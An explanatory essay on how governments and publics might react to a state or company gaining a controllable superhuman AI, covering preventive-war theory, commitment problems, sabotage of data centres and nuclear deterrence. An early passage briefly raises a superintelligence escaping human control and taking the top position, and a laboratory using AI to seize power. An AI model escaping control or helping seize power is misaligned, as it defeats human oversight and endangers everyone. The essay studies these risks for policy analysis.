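# How rival governments and the public would react if a state or company obtained a controllable superhuman AI

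## The scenario and the terms needed to discuss it

A controllable superhuman AI is one that performs well above human level and reliably does what its holder, a state or a company, wants. Nobody had announced such a system by December 2026, but several American developers are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, as Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). A growing literature in international relations covers how others would react if one of them succeeded. Most of it concerns the United States and China, which lead in AI development. Russia matters more for its nuclear arsenal than for its AI. The public matters because it can influence how governments react.

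Reactions could start before the system works, because a rival that waits until then may no longer be able to interfere. Much of the literature therefore deals with the period when a state or company is close to having such a system and outsiders are guessing how close.

### Why it matters that the system obeys

International relations scholars call the world of states anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above governments. A state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could turn that anarchy into a hierarchy with itself at the top, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). If the superintelligence escaped human control, the AI might take that position instead.

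Rivals would have reason to treat these two dangers differently. An uncontrolled system endangers its builder along with everyone else, so the builder has a selfish reason to stop and its rivals have a reason to help it stop. If the system obeys its holder, much of that common interest disappears. The more reliably it obeys, the more its holder gains by finishing it, and the more a rival's safety depends on the holder's intentions. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, not humanity's. Solving the technical problem of control would therefore leave the political problem unsolved and might make it worse.

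It also matters whose orders the system follows. Private firms do most of the frontier work in the United States. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. Segal warns that a laboratory with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power, which would threaten its own government too. Foreign governments may not distinguish between the firm and the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

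### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. This is close to the definition in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), but definitions vary. Rendall and colleagues require performance at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, adds the condition that the system must be able to improve itself and create new applications without human help, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The choice of definition affects the forecast. On a loose definition, a state could have AGI and gain rather little from it for some time, and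 a few writers hold that AGI already exists. Mueller's added condition is the property that leads enthusiasts to expect explosive growth and transformed armies soon after AGI arrives.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap between it and humans might resemble the gap between humans and frogs. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, uses the word for a more modest system, one that performs thousands of functions as well as people and some of them dramatically better. He expects it to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single threshold to alarm a rival. If he is right, "about to have a superhuman AI" describes a long period without clear boundaries, and leaders would struggle to tell when they had to act.

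A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for the holder to impose its will on all rivals. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, in which the holder secures its preferred outcomes across every lever of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. They doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. That would require a set of demanding technical successes against a state with second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack).

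Rivals may react anyway, because they act on what they believe. The worst fear that Patell and Guest describe is "trampling", in which the holder uses its advantage to end another state's existence. A rival can fear this without being sure it will happen, but it may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the holder is on course to get one, or that the holder would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect to catch up later. Each of these doubts weakens the case for desperate measures, so a forecast that ignores them will overstate the danger of war.

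### What rivals fear the holder could do

The most useful inventory of these fears comes from Mueller's *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for RAND. Mueller collected four capabilities that believers in AGI have said it could give a state:

- military and cyber offence against which other states cannot protect themselves
- strategic defences that make the holder invulnerable, above all to a large nuclear strike
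- economic growth so explosive that it shifts the international distribution of power
- control of information good enough to manipulate and "reprogram" a rival's political system

The four claims on the list are not equally urgent or plausible. Offence and defence are most alarming together, because a holder that could attack but not defend itself would still face retaliation. Growth would take effect more slowly. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which would give rivals time to adapt. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts the claim about control of information. He calls it fanciful that AGI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its master wanted, and thinks more scepticism and division are more likely.

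### Attack by the loser and attack by the winner

A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack uses force because the attacker thinks the rival is about to attack. Mueller notes that international law may permit preemptive attacks but usually forbids preventive ones. Bombing a data centre where a rival was still training its system would be preventive, but it would be preemptive if there were good evidence that the rival was about to launch an AI-directed assault. Writers on AI often ignore the distinction. Mazarr, for example, applies "preemptive" to strikes on a rival's AI progress. Mueller uses "preventive attack" broadly, to include cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of war. This broader meaning suits the subject because few people expect the first attack to be an invasion.

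Mueller's RAND paper considers how American or Chinese leaders would respond if their competitor seemed about to win the race to AGI, and how they would respond if their own state had won and then faced challenges to its new dominance. His typology of responses focuses on preventive action against the other side's AI development.

A state about to lose the race to AGI might attack because it fears that falling behind threatens its survival or its standing as a leading power. Mueller thinks that not knowing what AGI will do can put such a state under very strong pressure to act, but can also discourage its leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and date they cannot judge. China might instead choose to be a fast follower, a state that lets a rival pioneer a technology and then copies and deploys it. Beijing would then let the Americans reach AGI first, expect to put the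 technology to better use, and regard sabotage as damage to something it meant to copy.

The state that has just won has a different motive, which is to keep its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which the race might lead to preventive war. They judged war unlikely overall, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This differs from the usual picture of a desperate laggard attacking a peaceful leader, so a forecast of reactions has to include what the holder does next.

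Mueller also sorts preventive attacks by target and by means. The targets include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves and the people who build or finance them. The means range from information warfare and cyberattacks to sabotage, assassination and missile strikes. He emphasises how destructive or outrageous an act is and how easily the victim can trace it, because both affect how the victim can respond.

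### The range of reactions

Only the most severe reactions would involve violence. The table lists the possible reactions in rough order of severity, from mildest to most severe, with the circumstances that would favour each.

| Reaction | What it consists of | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Carrying on as before | Leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, or think the holder's lead will not last |
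| Copy | Letting the holder go first, then reproducing and deploying the technology | The follower expects to be better at putting AI to use |
| Steal | Taking models, methods or designs by espionage | Public information is not enough to copy from |
| Race | Speeding up a programme of one's own, perhaps with less care for safety | The gap still looks closable |
| Restrict | Denying a competitor chips, equipment, money or markets | The reacting state controls something the competitor needs |
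| Bargain | Trading limits, guarantees or a share of the benefits | Each side can believe the other's promises |
| Seize | Taking over a company or its system by law or by force | The holder is a company within the government's reach |
| Sabotage | Covert or deniable damage by cyber or physical means | The attacker expects to escape blame or heavy retaliation |
| Strike | Open military attack | Leaders fear the holder more than they fear war |

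The order is not strict. Bargaining does less harm than restriction, but it ranks higher here because it asks the holder to give up part of what it has won, usually with a harsher step threatened or implied. States can also combine reactions. Mueller expects a fast follower to prioritise espionage, and a state that races may also restrict its competitor. The 2025 thesis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance and that the threat of sabotage can deter such bids. Most of the reactions in the table are unavailable to the public. It can protest, vote, sue or refuse to buy, and it has its largest effect by making restriction or seizure easier or harder for a government.

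### Who leads at the end of 2026

The United States leads and China is second. By Segal's figures, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the linked processors that train and run AI models, and China had about 15 percent. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers in AI, but not Russia.

The gap between the models themselves is smaller. The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American ones are closed and available only through their makers' services. Since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of capability. The estimate depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are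 open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

All these figures compare released models. The leading laboratories have stronger systems that they have not released, so the gap between what an American company has in-house and what a Chinese one can build may be longer than the published lags, and outsiders have no good way to measure it. Patell and Guest also raise the possibility of compounding, in which a slightly better AI speeds up work on its successor and a small lead grows into a large one. If that happened, a lead of a few months would matter more in AI than in the development of a fighter aircraft.

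### What kinds of evidence exist

Rendall and colleagues observe that superintelligence remains a theoretical possibility and that policymakers have no experience with it. Nobody has seen rivals react to a state or company that has it, so every forecast relies on indirect evidence.

Strategic theory, which is based on how states behave when power shifts, is more useful for identifying the conditions that make an attack more likely than for estimating how likely one is. Game models express this reasoning mathematically. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) works out the most likely actions in a series of games about the race, and finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse or misalignment could create conditions for cooperation, so the result depends on which dangers the modeller includes. In war games, people play the decision-makers. In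 the exercises that RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes, participants' views of how much the first state to reach AGI would gain shaped how seriously they considered options that could destabilise relations with China. The players held those views before the exercises, and their decisions put no real country at risk.

Historical cases show how states made decisions under real danger, especially when they considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme. But everyone can recognise a nuclear test as a threshold, and there may never be an equivalent for AI. Official statements show what governments want others to believe, which may differ from what they would do. Thefts, export controls and attacks on data centres are actual conduct, but they are reactions to systems weaker than the one in the scenario, or to disputes that had little to do with AI. Opinion polls have a similar limit, since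 respondents are describing how they feel about an event they have not experienced.

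## Theory: why an expected shift in power can lead to attack

War destroys things that both sides want. Two governments that could foresee how a war would end would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting and share what the war would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treated the central puzzle about war as what prevents rational leaders from reaching such a bargain if one always exists. A forum post on superintelligence, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, illustrates the bargain with two imaginary countries. If Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville, Weakville could hand over 80 percent of the expected spoils, and both would avoid the war.

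Fearon found two convincing answers. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff. The second is the commitment problem. The two sides may agree completely about who is stronger and what each wants, but one of them cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later. Both problems arise when a rival is close to obtaining superhuman AI, but the commitment problem is the one that explains why a state might attack a rival that has done it no harm.

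### How the commitment problem works

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind several apparently different causes of war. The mechanism works as follows, where state A is about to lose power relative to state B.

1. A and B are dividing something that yields benefits every year, such as territory, trade or influence.
2. A can fight now and expect to secure a share that reflects its present strength, although the war will destroy part of the total.
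3. To prevent this, B must offer A at least as much as A could expect from fighting.
4. B cannot pay all of that at once. Even the whole of this year's benefit may be too little, so the rest has to take the form of promises about later years.
5. By then B will be stronger and will do better by demanding a new division. A foresees this, gives the promises little weight, and attacks while it still can.

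Powell put the condition for war into one line. Let V be the present value of all the benefits to be divided, M what a state could secure for itself by fighting, t the current period, and δ (the discount factor) the value today of a benefit worth 1 next period. The bargain fails when

δM_B(t+1) − M_B(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side is the amount by which B's strength grows in one period. The right side is what peace saves, which is the total the two states could share minus what they could get by fighting. War follows when the left side is larger. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, this simplifies to the condition that B's gain in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the stake that survives a war, must exceed the fraction that the war destroys. A gain of 0.4 would then lead to war only if the war destroyed less than about 29 percent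 of the stake. The speed of the shift also matters, because a slow shift gives the two sides time to adjust their bargain as it happens.

This can happen even if B is not aggressive. Fearon assumed that the states understand each other's motives perfectly and that both want to avoid the costs of war. In his account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example was the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated Gulf oil would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on that oil. Similarly, a government could be sure that the holder of a superhuman AI would never bomb it and still fear the terms the holder would set on trade, borders and alliances.

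History gives the mechanism some support, but less than its logic might suggest. Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for not being attacked, but the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia would have had no reason to keep it. But Fearon thought it hard to argue that this fear produced the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear made them more willing to risk war. Fearon also cited the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives rarely cause a war on their own.

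### A worked example

Suppose A and B are disputing a stake worth 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stream of benefits is worth 10. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but only with probability 0.2 once B has a controllable superhuman AI. A loses c by fighting, whoever wins. A does not know whether B's project will work, and assigns probability q to its success.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − c, or 6 − c.

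If A waits, B can offer it at most the whole stake for this year, worth 1. What comes next depends on the project. If B succeeds, B will concede only enough to stop A from fighting, which is A's weakened war value of 2 − c. That value cannot fall below zero in this example, because A can always give in instead of fighting. If B fails, A keeps a share worth 6, in line with its present strength. Since these later amounts begin a year from now, they count for nine tenths of their value:

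Value of waiting = 1 + 0.9 × [q × max(0, 2 − c) + (1 − q) × 6]

When war costs 1, attacking is worth 5 and waiting is worth 6.4 − 4.5q, so A attacks if it believes that q, B's chance of success, is above about 0.31. When war costs 3, attacking is worth 3 and waiting is worth 6.4 − 5.4q, so A attacks only if it believes q is above about 0.63. When war costs 5, attacking is worth 1, and A can get 1 by waiting even if B is certain to succeed. At that cost or higher, A never attacks.

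| Cost of war to A | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting if B is certain to succeed | A attacks if its belief in B's success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.9 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| 5 or more | 1 or less | 1.0 | never |

The military balance is the same in every row, and A always loses two thirds of its chance of victory if B succeeds. A's choice still ranges from attacking on a slight suspicion to not attacking at all, depending on what its leaders believe about the project and what they expect a war to cost. Two leaders with identical forces and intelligence reports could therefore choose differently if one concluded from the reports that the project had a 25 percent chance of success and the other concluded 70 percent. A cost of 5 is half the value of everything in dispute, and nuclear retaliation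 would surely exceed that in most disputes.

Concessions by B make A less willing to attack, but not by much. The example assumes that B gives up the entire stake for a year, which is the most it can offer. If A receives only its usual 0.6 that year, the probability of B's success above which A would attack falls to 0.22 for a war cost of 1 and 0.56 for a war cost of 3. A would attack even at a cost of 5 if it were about 93 percent sure that B would succeed. Concessions have a limited effect because even the largest is small compared with what A stands to lose in all the later years.

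The results depend more on the assumption that A can do no worse than zero. That assumption fits a dispute over territory or trade, where a state that gives in loses only the prize, but not the trampling that Patell and Guest describe, which a state would not survive. Suppose that A would lose a further 10, as much as the whole stake is worth, if B succeeded, but not if A were defeated in a war today. Then A would attack at a war cost of 5 whenever it put B's chance of success above about 0.38. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, gives a reason to take this version seriously. Its first premise is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party lost power or that China ceased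 to be a great power. If Chinese leaders did expect that, a high cost of war would restrain them less than the table suggests.

A has less reason to attack if its leaders doubt that B's system will work, that it will give B a decisive advantage, or that B will use that advantage against A. If they thought each of these steps 60 percent likely and treated them as independent, they would put the chance of all three at about 22 percent, which is too low for an attack even when war costs only 1. At 80 percent each, the chance of all three is 51 percent, enough for an attack at a cost of 1 but not at a cost of 3. Leaders can thus think each step more likely than not and still have good reason to wait. The third doubt is the least reassuring, because Fearon's argument implies that a stronger state will use its leverage even if it bears no ill will.

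### Why the holder's promises would be hard to believe

States have lived with large shifts in power before, partly because a government that breaks a treaty loses trade, allies and the trust of anyone it wants to deal with later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that superintelligence would make the commitment problem unusually severe because a holder with a decisive advantage could ignore those penalties. The post estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a state which alone develops superintelligence would gain such an advantage. This estimate is a personal judgement, and much of the argument's force depends on it.

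Patell and Guest separate two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might be trivial to a United States with powerful AI. If AI brought enormous economic growth, a fine that seems huge now would no longer deter it. An aggressive government could therefore keep its promises until it had the advantage, then break them. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they are able to dominate other countries. A rival could therefore believe an American president's assurances and still worry about the next president.

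Public promises are especially weak here. They normally work because leaders who break them face anger at home and abroad, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the country appeared to benefit. Measures that would make aggression difficult or impossible for the holder are more promising. The forum post suggests an AI that is unwilling to help its host country disempower others, and better lie detection, which might show whether leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign. Both are speculative, and the first would require rivals to verify the behavior of the holder's most secret system.

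Fearon described an older remedy, in which a rising state gives away some of its new strength so that its rivals have less reason to attack. European powers did something like this through "compensation", by which a state that gained territory allowed others to make matching gains. The holder of a superhuman AI could do the equivalent by sharing the system or the computing power behind it. This would address the commitment problem directly, since it would reduce the shift in power without asking rivals to trust a promise. The holder would also have to give up much of what it had raced to obtain.

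Handing over part of a source of power creates its own commitment problem, because the recipient can use it to demand more. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for further concessions. According to Fearon's later work, which Powell summarises, states can avoid war over such concessions if they can make them in small steps that each change the balance only slightly, and the danger comes from a large jump. IAPS says that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the gap between American and Chinese capabilities matters instead. If so, gradual progress would leave more room for bargaining than a sudden breakthrough would.

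Better information could make war less likely by correcting exaggerated fears, or more likely by confirming accurate ones. The forum post observes that satellites can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but cannot show which algorithms are running inside it. In the worked example, when war costs 1, an inspection that lowered A's belief from 0.5 to 0.1 would prevent an attack. When war costs 3, an inspection that raised it from 0.5 to 0.9 would cause one. Powell made a similar point about 1939, when Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler.

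### How likely an attack is

The most direct application of this theory to AI is the study by Burdette and Demelash, which RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of the founders of Anthropic, quotes the four variables on which they think the danger depends:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
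- how effective the different ways of preventing it would be
- how much each of them would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the rival makes excessive demands without fighting

All but the second, effectiveness, have a counterpart in the worked example. The shift is A's fall from 0.6 to 0.2, the cost is c, and the expectation of conflict leads A to assume that B will use its new strength. The example omits effectiveness because it treats war as settling the dispute for good, but a real attack on data centres might only delay the project. When war costs 1, each cut of ten percentage points in B's chance of success is worth 0.45 to A. An attack that cut the chance from 80 to 40 percent would be worth 1.8, less than a fifth of the stake, before A subtracted the costs of the attack and of B's reply. An attack that cut it only to 72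 percent would be worth 0.36. Many operations that would hurt a rival would therefore not be worth carrying out.

Burdette and Demelash judged war unlikely overall after working through their three scenarios. They think it is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent this outcome and that they could avoid a general war that might ruin them anyway. In those circumstances, Burdette and Demelash warn, leaders "might roll the iron dice". Leaders would feel much less pressure to attack if they expected AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, since they would have time to catch up.

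Burdette and his colleagues reached their low estimate by reasoning through scenarios, and others who use much the same theory disagree with it. Patell and Guest place it at the low extreme of published views on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and the MAIM thesis at the high extreme. The worked example shows how views can differ so widely. Someone who thinks that a superintelligent rival is probable, that its advantage would be permanent and that sabotage has little downside will end up near the top of the table, while someone who expects slow diffusion and nuclear escalation will end up at the bottom. The title of a July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, includes both the concern and the low estimate.

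Clark argues that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also persuade them that they must not let a rival get there first. He concludes that the danger depends largely on whether national leaders are convinced that AGI will transform the world. Making an attack more difficult is less likely to have this side effect. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attacker could not stop a project by destroying a few critical sites. An attack would then require more resources and achieve less, but these measures would not reassure the rival about what the holder intends.

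### Why the holder might strike first

The theory helps explain why Burdette and Demelash think a monopolist is more likely to attack than a laggard. A monopolist also expects its relative power to decline, in its case when someone else builds such a system.

Reversing the worked example shows this. B now has the AI and would win a war with probability 0.8. If A builds its own system, B's chance falls back to 0.4. The swing is as large as the one A faced, but B attacks on weaker evidence. At a war cost of 1, B attacks if it puts A's chance of catching up above about 0.27, whereas A's threshold was 0.31. At a cost of 3, B's threshold is 0.51 and A's was 0.63. At a cost of 5, A would never have attacked, but B still does if it puts the chance above about 0.72. B never attacks if war costs 7 or more.

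The difference arises because B already receives most of the yearly benefit, so its rival has less to offer it in return for waiting, and because B has more to lose. B also has reasons to act that the calculation leaves out. It knows what its system can do, whereas a state that is losing the race has to guess. It can hardly expect to remain the only holder for long if rivals keep copying and catching up as they have so far. The system might also make an attack easier by finding weaknesses in a rival's networks, or less risky by improving B's defences.

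Powell described another motive for attack that could apply to a monopolist. A state must keep paying for the forces that deter its rivals. If paying indefinitely would cost more than the expected cost of a war that would remove the threat, the state may prefer war even when deterrence is working. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely could push the United States into war or towards dictatorship, and that leaders might have to consider starting a war at the best moment. The United States did not start that war, so the letter is evidence only that a leader in such a position took the option seriously. The holder of a superhuman AI that had to watch every large data centre in the world might reason the same way.

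An advantage for whoever attacks first would strengthen the motive. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If attacking first raises the chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, measured as shares of the stake, then under any peaceful bargain at least one side would do better by attacking. Fearon doubted that this often causes wars by itself, and pointed out that the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. That is less reassuring for AI, because no state has yet faced a rival with superhuman cyber weapons.

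There are good reasons to doubt that a holder would act on these motives. A holder has the most reason to attack when its lead is large enough to win a war but too short-lived to rely on, and that combination may never occur. If a small lead compounds into a larger one, the holder can stay ahead by continuing to work, and an attack would put that lead at risk. If the lead is small, the holder cannot count on winning. The laggard, by contrast, would be most alarmed by a lasting monopoly, so the two kinds of attack tend to depend on opposite expectations about how long the lead will last.

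The practical obstacles to an attack also apply to both sides. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The holder of a superhuman AI would face the same long list of targets, and would have to keep finding new ones for as long as it wanted to remain the only holder. Its AI might help with the search, but unless the AI could also protect it from the rival's nuclear weapons, attacking would probably do the holder so much harm that it would prefer to wait, even with a monopoly.

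## Theory: whether superhuman AI would undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons restrain both the winner and the loser of an AI race as long as each can still destroy the other's cities. They also let a state that has fallen behind in AI refuse demands it cannot accept. Rivals would therefore see a controllable superhuman AI as a threat to their survival mainly if they thought it could disarm them.

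### What a second strike protects

To retaliate after an attack, a state needs enough surviving nuclear weapons and a command system that still works well enough to use them. The total number of weapons matters less than how hard they are to find and destroy. The United States divides its weapons among submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Britain relies only on submarines.

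In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's view that nuclear weapons were revolutionary less for their destructive power than because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a small country facing a determined great power needed a strong ally. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If AI made the holder's economy many times larger than everyone else's, a nuclear-armed rival would be in roughly North Korea's position.

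Fearon compares a conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. On this view, the holder of a superhuman AI could coerce a nuclear-armed rival on minor matters but could not safely dictate who governs it.

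### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also runs a podcast. They described three ways to defeat a second strike:

- destroy all the rival's weapons before it can launch them, which strategists call a "splendid first strike"
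- disable the command and communications systems through which its leaders would order retaliation
- build missile defences that stop whatever it launches

A forum essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, adds a fourth, which is to keep the victim from choosing to retaliate. The attacker might take away the victim's power in steps too small to justify nuclear war, or manipulate the victim's leaders.

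For a splendid first strike, the attacker would have to find every submarine, truck, bomber and silo and hit them all at almost the same time. Submarines are the hardest targets. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the quietest boats are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could be ruinous. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits, but according to Winter-Levy it was never good enough to make a disarming attack possible.

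An attack on the command system would face similar difficulties. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may tell the commander what to do if Britain no longer exists, and the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation after its leaders were dead.

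Missile defences have less than half an hour to pick out real warheads from cheap decoys and hit them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Small chances of failure add up quickly when an attacker has to destroy many weapons. Suppose a rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three survive, and there is only about a 5 percent chance that none does. If the attacker also has a missile defence that stops nine out of ten survivors, its chance of escaping all retaliation rises to about 74 percent. A defence that stops 99 out of 100 raises it to about 97 percent. Attack and defence therefore reinforce each other, and neither has to be perfect. But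 assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, because weapons on the same submarine survive together and a decoy that works once will probably work many times.

How much retaliation an attacker would accept is a political question. Most academic specialists think a first strike makes no sense unless it is almost perfect, because even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. American policymakers have long put more weight on limiting damage, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Even if AI never made a perfect strike possible, it could matter a great deal to a government that thinks this way.

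### Why more intelligence might not be enough

Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI is unlikely to provide either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. He accepts that an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders would change everything, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five biggest problems. Short of that, he thinks it more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do.

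A superhuman AI could not rehearse a first strike, which would happen once, against an opponent doing its best to prevent it. The operators of a national air traffic system, by contrast, can correct its faults over years of use. Thousands of uncertain steps in the attack would have to go right. Fearon does not see how an AI could reliably estimate the chance of success, and a president would have to risk the country's cities on that estimate.

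An AI also could not predict a random choice. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, the AI cannot work out which one he chose until he sends the order. Defenders can likewise use missiles that change course unpredictably. They can protect their command systems by separating them more strictly from outside networks and securing the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

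Even if missile defence became nearly perfect, states could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, such as by smuggling them or placing them in advance. Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances.

Finally, the delay between an idea and a fielded weapon favours the defender. If an AI invented an excellent way to run a drone swarm, people would still have to make thousands of design and policy decisions and train an army to use it. Many countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads, need no advanced AI.

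Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a more theoretical argument in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin's review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains the book's two main reasons for doubting that computers can give a commander a complete picture of the battlefield. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. Deciding what to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply, and collecting more data of the same doubtful quality does not help.

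The second reason is computational. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule some of them out, but a computer has to reconcile each new reading with all the others, and in the worst cases the work grows faster than anyone can add computing power. The calculation could then take far too long to locate a missile truck before it moves.

Lin points out two ways around this: the worst cases may rarely arise in practice, and an approximate answer may need far less computing than an exact one. Neither offers much assurance to someone planning a first strike, because the defender can try to create the worst case, and an approximate answer that misses a submarine is a failure. But Geist argues only that nobody can guarantee a solution in general, which does not prove that a particular country's submarines will stay hidden. Winter-Levy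 is also unsure whether the problem is impossible to compute.

Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. Lin notes that the defender can also test its countermeasures on its own forces, while the attacker has to guess what they are.

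### What a working deterrent would leave exposed

A nuclear deterrent protects a state's existence much better than its other interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help its first users take or hold territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. If China had such AI first, for example, better targeting might help it disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The gains could be especially large, at least for a while, if one side could secure its own networks and cripple the other's, though Fearon does not know whether that is realistic. He guesses that once several states have AGI, it will favour defenders on land, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance.

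*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that proposed MAIM, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which the AI's holder subdues its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which the holder also overturns the nuclear balance. Rivals would want to prevent both. But a rival that expected the holder to gain only subnuclear dominance could count on surviving, so it would have good reason to race, steal or bargain and much less reason to risk a nuclear war.

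Fearon also concedes that AI could set off new arms races. If AI made a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, the threatened state would try to restore its deterrent with more warheads, more decoys and wider dispersal. It might also authorize lower-ranking officers to launch weapons if an attack cut off the leadership. These measures can preserve its ability to retaliate while making an accident more likely.

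Fearon worries most about wider access to weapons of mass destruction, especially biological and chemical ones. Deterrence does little against individuals and small groups, and AI could give them abilities that only states have had. This danger would threaten both the holder and its rivals, so it could push them to cooperate, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did against the spread of nuclear weapons. Agreeing on controls would be harder than it was then, because the same research has great civilian value.

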